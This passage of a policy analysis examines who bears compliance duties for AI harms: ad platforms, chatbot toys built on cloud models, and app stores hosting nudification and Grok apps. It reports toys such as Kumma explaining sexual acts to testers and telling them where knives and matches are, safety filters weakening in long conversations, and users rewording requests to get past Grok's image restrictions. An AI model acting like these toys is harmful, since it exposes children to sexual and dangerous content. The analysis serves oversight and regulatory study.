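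Together, the rulings make each party responsible for the steps it helped to determine. By that reasoning, the platform should be responsible for a background or headline that it added on its own initiative, since its influence over the ad is more direct than IAB Europe's was over any one website. But the rulings interpret data protection law, which gives people rights against each jointly responsible company, whatever the companies have agreed between themselves. Advertisers have no equivalent rule to use against a clause that makes them solely responsible.

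*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. All 680 used a ready-made banner from one of the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of them, about 80, met three minimum conditions based on EU law: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

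The researchers also tested banner designs on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain with so few participants, but the effect is large and fits what site owners seemed to expect when they hid the button. Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators could focus on banner suppliers, since fixing a few products would change many websites.

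EU lawmakers are considering something similar. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting visitors refuse with one click, barring sites from asking again for six months, and requiring most websites to obey a preference sent by the browser. The proposal had not reached final negotiations by October 2026, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). A browser setting would let people make the choice once, without relying on each site's banner.

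The record on tracking gives good reason to doubt that millions of advertisers will each find and correct a platform's defaults. Most of the websites did not correct the defaults for a banner that had to meet only three simple conditions. Meta could change its default once for everyone, at very little cost.

The comparison is weaker on what has to be checked. Consent is largely a formality, and a supplier could fix the banners centrally because one lawful banner can serve thousands of sites with few changes. Whether an ad is true depends on facts that the shop knows and the platform does not, such as whether the kettle is really steel or the discount ended last week, so Meta cannot check every claim centrally. It can, however, leave prices, offers and the product's appearance alone unless the advertiser approves a change.

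Advertisers also have more incentive to correct mistakes than website owners do. A website owner and an advertising network both gain when a visitor consents, so neither has much reason to correct a misleading banner. An advertiser loses money and goodwill when an ad shows its product incorrectly, and at least one agency, Exverus, removed live ads to get rid of Meta's changes. That incentive disappears when the mistake makes the product more appealing. An ad that wrongly promises an unbeatable price may sell more kettles, and both the shop and the platform would profit until somebody complained.

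## Cloud APIs: toys built on models meant for adults

In advertising, one company owned the model, the tool and the platform, but a toy with a chatbot inside usually involves several companies that know little about each other. The toy maker, as the integrator, opens an account with a model developer, pays for access through a cloud API, and writes the instructions that make the model talk like a teddy bear. The toy needs little more than a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, because the model runs on remote servers.

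The developer's servers handle every conversation, but they receive only the words, and the developer may not know that they come from a toy.

### What a developer can do from its servers

A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its model. When PIRG, an American consumer group, asked OpenAI about toys for its 2025 toy safety report, OpenAI pointed to its policy, which requires customers to "keep minors safe" and forbids exposing them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). A policy takes little effort to issue and binds every customer from the first day, but it helps only if customers obey it or the developer finds out that they don't.

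A developer can also vet its customers by asking who they are and what they are building before it gives them access. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess this from their traffic. If it learns that a customer makes toys, it can ask for test results, refuse access or monitor the account more closely.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's words or the model's answer and block what they classify as harmful. Cloud services differ in who has to switch them on. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure, which rents out OpenAI's models, screened prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Google's Gemini API let any customer loosen its adjustable filters but always blocked some material, such as content that endangers children. Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, left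 customers to set up its filtering tool, Guardrails. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives customers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not determine whether customers have to use them.

A filter that is on by default protects users even when the integrator is careless. However, the categories it covers, such as hateful, sexual and violent content, suit adults better than children. The filter would probably let through directions to the kitchen knives or instructions for striking a match, because neither falls into those categories.

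Developers can also give customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on, which doesn't require inspections. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used the product's built-in guardrails and filters. OpenAI's copyright indemnity has similarly excluded customers who disabled or ignored its filtering or safety features. An integrator that loosens a filter to make its product livelier may have to pay its own costs if a publisher sues. These indemnities cover only copyright claims, so they give a toy maker no reason to protect children, but a developer could offer similar terms for child safety.

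After the sale, a developer can monitor traffic and cut off customers who break the rules, and OpenAI says it does both. Monitoring works well for text that is harmful whoever reads it, but less well for toys, because an explicit conversation with a chatbot may be lawful if the user is an adult, and the text may not show that the user is five. Cutting off a customer is the developer's strongest measure, but the customer can look for another supplier.

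### Kumma in November 2025

FoloToy's Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside. When PIRG tested it in 2025, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could select other models on a web page. PIRG also bought Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, and a wheeled robot called Miko 3. A fourth toy could not stay online long enough to be tested.

The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex, violence and religion. In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge adult topics or refer the user to a grown-up. Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, was the weakest on household dangers. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

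Kumma did worse in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Once a researcher mentioned a sexual term, the bear explained it, added explicit ideas unprompted, and asked the user which sounded most fun. It also brought up sexual role-play involving teachers and students. The researchers thought it unlikely that a child would ask such questions in the same way, but they were surprised by how readily the bear took up the subject and escalated it.

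Those sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o, but the bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The bear failed with both developers' models, which suggests the problem was in the layer the two setups shared, which FoloToy built. Unlike some of the other companies, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards.

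GPT-4o contributed too. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. That weakness matters more in a toy that invites a child to keep talking than in most office software.

Miko 3's design avoided much of this problem by keeping almost no memory from one question to the next. A long conversation was more like a series of first questions, which may make the robot a duller companion but leaves less room for the conversation to drift. The toy maker can impose such a limit without changing the model.

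Miko 3 also had a fault that model developers were unlikely to catch. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game with a user whose recorded age was five. Talking about a popular game is harmless in most products, and the error came from the toy's speech recognition, so finding the fault required testing the finished toy.

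After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI blocked FoloToy's access, and FoloToy suspended sales. Daily Tribune (2026) reported in January that the halt was temporary, as toy makers at the Consumer Electronics Show were giving assurances that they took precautions. OpenAI was able to cut off a customer, but it did so only after outsiders had bought the bear and talked to it for an hour. Its own monitoring had either missed such conversations or had not led to action.

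### How easily a toy maker could sign up

In March 2026 PIRG published a second report, on how models that their developers consider unsuitable for children end up in toys. The researchers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. They called their company PIRG AI Toy Inc., according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of the five platforms asked "no substantive vetting questions". They requested basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and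 teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story, identifies the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for customers who build products for children | Vetting questions at sign-up | Simulated bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed if they keep minors safe | None of substance | Built |
| Google | 13 | Forbidden | None of substance | Built |
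| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with age-appropriate safeguards and a notice that the product uses AI | Intended use, and whether for minors | Built |
| Meta | 13 | Not reported | None of substance | Not built |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms lack the age limit in the consumer terms | None of substance | Not built |

Google has the strictest rule in the table, since it bars products that children are likely to use, yet PIRG found five toys for sale that were advertised as running on Gemini. Anthropic asked the right question, but the researchers could still build the bear there. NBC News also found that Anthropic's supplementary terms for products aimed at minors never appeared if a customer registered as an individual instead of an organisation, which a one-person toy business might do innocently.

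The test did not put these chatbots into a physical toy, and the 15 minutes measure only how low the barrier to entry is. A developer might examine an account more closely once it produces real traffic, but by then the first toys would already have reached children.

PIRG also found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models. Some misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and others claimed to use both OpenAI and Google, so a parent cannot rely on the label. FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1 in March, months after its suspension. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked but did not explain further. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have lied, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access through a reseller, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

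OpenAI replied that it has strict policies that every developer must uphold, acts against violators, and runs classifiers to help prevent anyone from using its services to harm minors. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of every customer who plans to make something for children. That seems a modest request, and a question on the sign-up form would provide most of the list.

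### The tests a year later

PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row and directed researchers to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes PIRG's December 2025 report on the bunny, after which Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review".

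A newcomer, the $120 AI Panda from GoLabs, listed ten places in the house to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

The table covers six of the seven toys. The last column gives what PIRG and press reports reveal about the model inside.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
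| Kumma (FoloToy) | Explicit in long conversations | Cut off such conversations | GPT-4o by default in 2025, others selectable; FoloToy claimed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, but OpenAI said its access was revoked |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Explicit | Explicit again | None |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | No result | Explicit; knives and matches | None |
| Grok rocket (Curio) | Refused most dangerous questions | Listened whenever it was on | Privacy policy in 2025 listed OpenAI and Perplexity among companies that might receive data |
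| Miko 3 (Miko) | Mostly referred users to an adult; sometimes protested when they left | Protested less; owners can switch the chatbot off | Undisclosed in 2025; Miko said a sister robot ran "GPT", and a Google case study implied that Gemini helped with safeguards |
| Kamomo (Ropet) | No result | Took photos even in Minor Mode | None |

So the model is reasonably certain for only one toy in one year, Kumma in 2025. Even there the owner could change it.

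Comparing the bear with the bunny doesn't show whether pressure from a model's developer makes a toy safe. FoloToy's bear improved after OpenAI cut the company off, while Alilo suffered no known suspension and its bunny failed again. But FoloToy also halted its own sales, faced bad publicity worldwide, and may have changed the model, the instructions and the filters all at once. Nobody knows which change mattered, or whether the bear was using OpenAI's model when either company last commented on it. The bunny may have used a different developer's model in each test.

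PIRG's results also depend a good deal on chance. The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question, and Murray and colleagues describe their results as a sample. If a toy fails in one long conversation out of twenty, a tester who holds ten such conversations has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. A clean result for Kumma is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence. An explicit answer from the bunny proves at least that it can give one.

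Testers who push a toy towards sex or knives also aren't measuring how it behaves in ordinary play. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews products for families, found in January that 27% of the answers in its own test of AI toys were unsuitable for children, although every toy had safeguards. That share, too, depends on what the testers asked, but it does show that the problem was not limited to the toys PIRG picked.

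An experiment could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the toy maker's safeguards. Researchers could put all four combinations of two models and two sets of product-level safeguards into the same bear, then run the same long conversations many times through each. If the answers improved mainly when the safeguards changed, the toy maker's work would matter most, and if they improved mainly when the model changed, the choice of developer would matter most. Toy makers and developers could run this experiment together cheaply, and regulators could ask for the results.

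For now, the most useful comparison is probably between two toys in the 2025 tests. Curio's rocket seems to have used OpenAI's models, as Kumma did, yet it refused to discuss weapons even in a long game about Norse warriors. This suggests that a toy maker can do a lot to restrict a model meant for adults, although the only evidence about Curio's supplier is a list in its privacy policy.

### The toy maker's duty and the developer's

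The toy maker is the only company in the chain that knows for certain that it is making a toy. It chooses the model, writes the instructions, decides how much of a conversation the toy remembers, and can have the finished toy tested before anyone buys it. Some of the problems PIRG found had nothing to do with a language model. For example, Ropet's pet photographed a researcher even though a setting meant to prevent new photos was on. Cross said in a statement that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked more diligently. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, published the statement with a letter urging the companies to disclose their testing.

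Putting the duty on the toy maker would also match how the law treats older hazards. American law limits the lead in a toy no matter who supplied the paint. A parent deals with one company and does not need to know which model the toy uses.

Many of these companies are small, foreign and hard to punish. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China. A firm that cannot keep its robot online is unlikely to hold hour-long test conversations with it, and a fine may never reach the firm. Alilo had a year's warning and had made a public promise, but its bunny still failed.

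A toy maker may also lose money by setting safer defaults. The simplest protection against long conversations is to end them or to clear the toy's memory often. But a toy that forgets is less of a friend, and Common Sense Media found that some makers tie a child's attachment to subscription payments. Alilo charges $4.99 a month for the bunny's chatbot. In 2025, Miko 3 offered gems for daily use and sometimes suggested activities that needed a paid plan.

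The first argument for putting the compliance burden on the developer is that one change to its terms or filters reaches more toys than any single toy maker can. PIRG applied to five companies, while Senators writing to the Federal Trade Commission in March counted more than 2,000 Amazon results for "AI toys", though these will have included duplicates and irrelevant products. The developer also knows its own model's weaknesses best.

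Developers have already judged these models unsuitable for young children. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that nobody under 13 may use them, yet its policy allows toy makers to build products for three-year-olds. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the Senators objected that OpenAI's GPT models "were never designed for children". PIRG's president, Park (2026), told supporters that AI companies must not outsource child safety to unknown firms.

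An age limit on ChatGPT does not show that a toy built on the same model is unsafe. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything, whereas a toy maker can limit the model to a few games and stories and add several filters. Miko told Newsweek that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks, which is possible, though outsiders cannot check it. But the argument holds only if the toy maker actually adds these protections, and a model developer that asks no questions does not know whether it did.

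A strict duty on developers would have drawbacks too. The developer cannot hear whether a speaker is a child or inspect the finished toy. If the largest companies refused all toy makers, some would move to less careful suppliers or to open-weight models, which a developer cannot cut off by closing an account. Kumma's owners could already switch developers from a web page. A developer that filtered every customer's traffic as if a child were listening would also make its model much less useful to hospitals, novelists and most other users.

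It makes sense to give each company the duties it can easily carry out. The toy maker should test the whole toy, including in long conversations, and be responsible for how it behaves. The developer should ask every new customer whether children will use the product, apply strict filters by default for customers that say yes, and keep a list of them. It should also tell the public when it has cut off a toy maker. At four of the five companies, these steps would have caught PIRG's simulated bear only if the applicant had answered honestly. But a customer that lied would have broken a clear term, and the developer could close the account without arguing about what the toy had done.

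Exempting the developer altogether would be a mistake. In the economic model of weak safety regulation described earlier, safety could fall when the regulator set a minimum standard only for the specialist. That risk seems not worth taking in a toy industry with thousands of small specialists and a few large suppliers.

The EU may slowly arrive at a similar division. From August 2028, an AI toy that needs an outside safety assessment could count as high-risk, and its maker would then need a written agreement with the model's supplier. Under Schnurr's proposed opt-out for suppliers, however, Google might not have to help a toy maker that ignored its ban on products for minors.

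### Pauses in California and New York

Two American states have chosen temporary bans instead of dividing the compliance duties. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a four-year ban on making and selling certain toys with AI companion chatbots for children under 16, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on 24 November. It covers the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys for children 12 and under, and begins on 22 February 2027. A Pennsylvania bill proposes a three-year ban.

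Both laws apply to the companies that make and sell the toy, and Giella mentions no duty for the company that supplies the model. State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the California bill, described it as a pause that gives lawmakers time to get the protections right. The laws therefore postpone deciding who should do what. But a pause does shift the burden of proof, because until now a toy could stay on sale unless somebody, usually a charity with a small budget, showed that it was dangerous.

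The pause also removes careful toys along with careless ones. Murray and colleagues mention a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary school English classes for foreign learners, and a good toy might do the same. Miko says it is working to comply with the state laws, and its robot's chatbot can already be switched off. If the robot is lawful without its chatbot, the pause will have produced a safer default for that product, though rather bluntly.

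Whether the laws cover a toy depends on the age of its intended users. A talking robot for fourteen-year-olds will be unlawful in California and lawful in New York. The groups behind the November campaign against AI toys found Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. A seller could try to escape either ban by raising the stated age without changing the toy, so regulators will have to look at the product and its advertising as well as the label.

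### What Amazon and eBay did

Online retailers don't see the model or the conversations, but they can remove toys from dozens of manufacturers in a few days. They mostly judge a physical product by its description and paperwork, whereas app stores can inspect software before listing it.

Belsky (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG had flagged. Three days later, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay in a letter to take all AI toys off sale until independent tests showed that they were safe, to warn families who already owned one, and to offer refunds. Verghese (2026) announced the letter in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* for Fairplay, which had organised it with Set@16 and Alliance 4 Children.

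The first replies were cautious. Amazon said it requires third-party sellers to comply with applicable laws and supports industry efforts on guardrails. eBay said it continually evaluates its policies and complies with the law. Neither state's ban had taken effect, so the law placed very few limits on what a toy could say.

Removing individual listings had already proved inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes a plush bunny for ages three and over that connected to ChatGPT and gave a British campaign group dangerous answers about sexual consent. Amazon removed the listing, but according to the campaigners, the same toy was back 48 hours later under another seller's name, and Amazon removed that listing too.

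*Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Fairplay's 2 December announcement that Amazon was well on the way to removing most toys with AI chatbots, including toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo. Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get approval first and to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Approving brands is a better design than removing individual listings, because a seller who returns under a new name has to pass the check again. Fairplay's Rachel Franz complained that a few toys had slipped through and that Amazon had not explained how approval would work. If approval relies on makers' own assurances, it may be unreliable, as Alilo's promise of a rigorous review shows.

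eBay went further on 4 December. It banned toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", on all its marketplaces worldwide, according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The words "or advertised" should make relabelling harder. Amazon's removals cover only its American and Canadian sites, and Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, quotes Franz's call for Amazon to extend them everywhere. The Guardian's campaigners had counted nearly 30 AI toys on Amazon's British site in late October.

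Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys marketed to children unless they meet its certification requirements, but it was among the shops that pulled toys after PIRG's report. Either Walmart's controls failed to stop those toys or the toys had met the requirements, which could happen if certification does not involve a long conversation with the toy.

Retailers took these steps voluntarily, in the Christmas season and under heavy publicity, and they can reverse them just as quickly. Their decisions also apply only to their own sites. In 2025 FoloToy sold Kumma directly from its own website and shipped it from China. California's ban on sales will apply to such a shop in principle, but the state may struggle to enforce it against a seller with no office or warehouse there. OpenAI or any other developer could still stop the bear from talking by closing the account, if it knew which account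 the bear used.

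## App stores: the distributor's duty to screen AI apps

Apple and Google run the two main app stores and, unlike Amazon with AI toys, can try a product before anyone downloads it. They decide whether to admit an app, display its age rating, usually handle the payments, and can remove the app later. They also see changes to the app itself, since Apple's *App Review* covers updates and in-app purchases as well as new apps.

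Most AI apps reach their model through a cloud API, so an app store's reviewer sees only the app's screens and the model's replies to a few test requests. If the developer switches to another model a week later, the app in the store stays the same, so nobody submits an update and the store doesn't review the change.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require app makers to give reviewers full access, keep remote services running during the review, and describe every new feature specifically. They also ban hidden or dormant features. But app makers describe their changes in notes that accompany a submission, and they can replace a model on a server without making one.

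### What the stores require of AI apps

Apple's one rule written specifically for AI concerns privacy. An app must clearly disclose when it shares personal data with other companies, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. The wording dates from 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land. *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, quotes a reviewer's checklist that requires the app to explain what data it will send, name the recipient and ask permission. In another post, *iOS App Review*, a developer complains of getting the same rejection after several attempted fixes. Apple's reviewers evidently check for the permission request, but these posts can't show how many apps get through without one.

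Apple relies on its general content rules to cover what a model produces. These forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". Apps with user-generated content must have a filter, a way to report offensive material and a way to block abusive users. In June 2026 Apple added that app makers are responsible for removing content that breaks this rule. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple will ask the maker to remove any such content it finds and provide a plan for doing better, and may take the app down until the maker shows improvement.

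Google's separate *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content to prevent material that Google Play already restricts, such as content that exploits children or deceives people. The apps must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The reports go to the app's maker, which should use them to improve its filters. Google does not ask the maker to forward them to the model's developer.

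Both stores place the compliance burden on the integrator. Google's *User Data* policy applies its privacy rules to third-party AI and keeps the app's maker responsible for compliance. A model developer that sells access through a cloud API and publishes no app of its own has no obligations to the stores under these rules.

### Nudification apps

In *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project (TTP) tested how well the stores enforce their bans on apps that undress people. Its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", then tested dozens of the top results and dozens of apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women who do not exist and asked the apps to undress them, or asked face-swap apps to put the women's faces on naked bodies. They used only free features.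 Where an app had none, they looked at the templates it offered to paying users.

They found 64 such apps, 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, with 38 in both. The analytics firm AppMagic put their total downloads at more than 705 million and their lifetime revenue at $117 million.

*Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project's April follow-up, used new accounts to search for seven terms and examined the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could undress women or show them in scanty clothing.

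| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| January: apps that could undress women | 47 | 55 |
| January: apps removed after the report | 28 according to Apple, 27 according to TTP | 31 |
| April: different apps in the search results | 46 | 49 |
| April: apps among them that could undress women | 18 | 20 |
| April: apps removed after the report | 15 | 7 |

The download figure doesn't measure how many people used these apps to undress someone, because many are marketed as general photo, video or face-swap tools. TTP also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. It reads Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people" as covering bikini pictures. The companion app Kindroid replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and the lawyer for Reface, a face-swap app, said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. The January and April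 totals overlap, so adding them would count some apps twice.

A much narrower count would still include many apps that plainly broke the rules. One app that Google advertised in its search results invited users to upload a photo of a real person and have AI remove the person's clothes. In three of TTP's seven Apple searches, the first result was an ad for a nudification app. When the researchers typed "AI NS" into Apple's search bar, the store suggested "image to video ai nsfw".

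Apple and Google can't inspect a model on someone else's server, but they could have run the same test TTP ran in April, which needed fewer than a hundred apps and no special access. They also know which words people search for and which companies pay to appear beside the results. Google's spokesperson said the company investigates when somebody reports a violation, which leaves the testing to outsiders.

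The reports led some developers to change their apps' defaults. DreamFace, which had made a video of a topless woman in January, refused to produce nudity in a later test. RemakeFace and Collart also refused, but all three still produced bikini pictures. The maker of AI Dress Up strengthened its Android filters after TTP's inquiry and said the iPhone version would take longer. These companies could evidently have set safer defaults earlier.

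In one case, an iPhone app called Uncensored AI warned users that its service provider, xAI, might process their images, which is the kind of disclosure Apple requires. When the researchers tapped "continue" and asked for a topless picture, the app produced one. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita in Tokyo, said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the moderation settings. In the same investigation, xAI's own Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. So xAI had a working safeguard in its own product, while a developer using its model had to discover and change a setting. Apple's required disclosure covered data processing and did not prevent the app from generating the image.

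### The request to remove X and Grok

On 9 January 2026, during the flood of sexualised images on X, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. Five days later, 28 organisations made a similar request to Google, according to UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

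Neither store removed X or Grok, but Apple had acted privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found both apps in breach of its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then judged that X had substantially resolved its violations, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, before approving a later version.

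MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with prompting xAI's changes. Apple may well have contributed, but the account comes from Apple, and regulators in several countries were pressing xAI at the same time. NBC News found in April that some users could still get similar images by rewording their requests. Google also kept both apps in its store, and no comparable account of its dealings with xAI seems to have emerged.

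A store's power over a large company comes mostly from the threat of removing its app. Apple could tell xAI to try again, which no integrator or user could do. But Apple made the threat in secret, so users had no warning during the review, and other app makers could not learn what standard it was applying.

### Older evidence on tracking and privacy labels

Two earlier store rules give some idea of when such rules change how apps behave. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If the user doesn't agree, iOS withholds the phone's advertising identifier. Previously, apps could read the identifier unless the user had found and turned on the setting that limited access.

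*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple had cut off the identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected details about the phone that can help to recognise it. Some apps used code on a server to agree on a substitute identifier, in breach of Apple's rules. Apple could enforce what its operating system controlled, but had much less success policing other companies' servers.

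Later research suggests that the prompt still did some good. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) found that after Apple introduced it, complaints about financial fraud fell in American areas with many iPhone users, relative to other areas. The evidence is indirect because the researchers compared areas and could not follow individual victims' data.

Privacy labels are a weaker kind of rule. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google in 2022, and both stores have the app's maker fill them in. In Kollnig and colleagues' sample, about four in five of the apps that claimed to collect no data contained at least one tracking library, and more than two thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,102 iPhone apps and found that inaccurate labels were common. Mozilla's *See No Evil*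 (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps.

These studies are three or four years old and concern data, not AI output, but they still help to sort the current rules. A rule against generating harmful content resembles the privacy label, since the store mostly has to rely on what the app maker says happens on the server. Reviewers can partly check the AI permission prompt, because they can see that it appears but not whether the data goes only where it indicates. iOS has no way to make a remote model safer that compares with how it withholds the advertising identifier.

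### Age checks and age ratings

In March 2025, Utah became the first American state to pass a law requiring app stores to do more for children, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. According to Ravia and Hammer's *Fifth Circuit Stays Injunctions Against Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026), stores must also display age ratings and information about content.

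The Texas law was due to start on 1 January 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas sued on free-speech grounds, and in December 2025 a federal district court blocked it. The dispute then went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas:

- On 28 May 2026 the appeals court temporarily let Texas enforce the law.
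- On 4 June it lifted the lower court's orders for the duration of the appeal and indicated that Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).
- On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito of the Supreme Court refused to intervene, in two one-sentence orders, as AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) reports.

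The law therefore took effect while the appeal continued. Alito gave no reasons, so his orders do not settle whether the law is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit also covers Louisiana, so its final ruling would affect that state's law.

California took a lighter approach in a law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and that is due to apply from 2027. The person setting up a device enters the user's age without having to prove it, and the operating system passes an age range to the apps. This gives an integrator a signal that the user is a child, which the toy makers' model suppliers lacked.

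Verifying a user's age only helps if the app's age rating is right. In April, TTP found 31 nudification apps whose ratings made them available to minors. In January, DreamFace was rated 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up in Apple's store. A thirteen-year-old in Texas could verify her age, get a parent's permission for what looks like an animation tool, and download an app that can make fake nude images of her classmates.

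App makers answer a questionnaire that determines their app's age rating. Google's spokesperson told TTP that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play, but the coalition relies on the makers' answers. In July the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter to Google warning that incorrect ratings can expose children to predators or sexual content, and that child-safety advocates fear they give parents a false sense of security. For an AI app, even an honest answer can become outdated when the underlying model changes.

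### How much to expect from the stores

There is a strong practical case for having app stores screen AI apps. Most countries outside China have only two large stores, and China already requires its stores to check how AI apps label their output. Stores can also reach integrators whom regulators would struggle to find. The apps TTP tested had makers in Henan, Khairpur, Vietnam and Yerevan, and several never answered its emails. Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC it was reviewing them, while the Commission has spent almost a year investigating X over Grok.

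Apple and Google also earn money from the apps they are supposed to police. They take up to 30% of in-app payments and sell the ads beside the search results. Based on the January figures, their combined commission over the apps' whole lifetimes could have been at most about $35 million. That is a tiny sum for either company, so greed alone is a poor explanation for lax enforcement. It seems more likely that they left the apps up because they faced no penalty for doing so, whereas regular testing costs money and wrongful removals lead to disputes.

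Enforcement is also uneven. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the maker of a small photo editor says Apple warned it in January 2026 that its developer account might be terminated, and that it then found risky templates involving kisses and hugs. This is the company's own account, and Apple accused it of repeatedly trying to evade review. Still, xAI got several rounds of discussion over far worse material. By contrast, the stores quickly removed apps that lawfully reported immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

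The objection from market power is harder to answer. Apple and Google defend their control over phones partly by arguing that their stores are safer than direct downloads, and the three senators warned that inaction over Grok would undermine that claim in court. A legal duty to screen would give both companies a new reason to keep rival stores out. They could also write safety rules that favour their own products. In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it implemented its tracking prompt. The AI prompt could raise similar questions, because an app that uses Apple's own model on the phone sends nothing to a third party and doesn't need the prompt. This protects privacy, but it also gives app makers a reason to prefer Apple's model.

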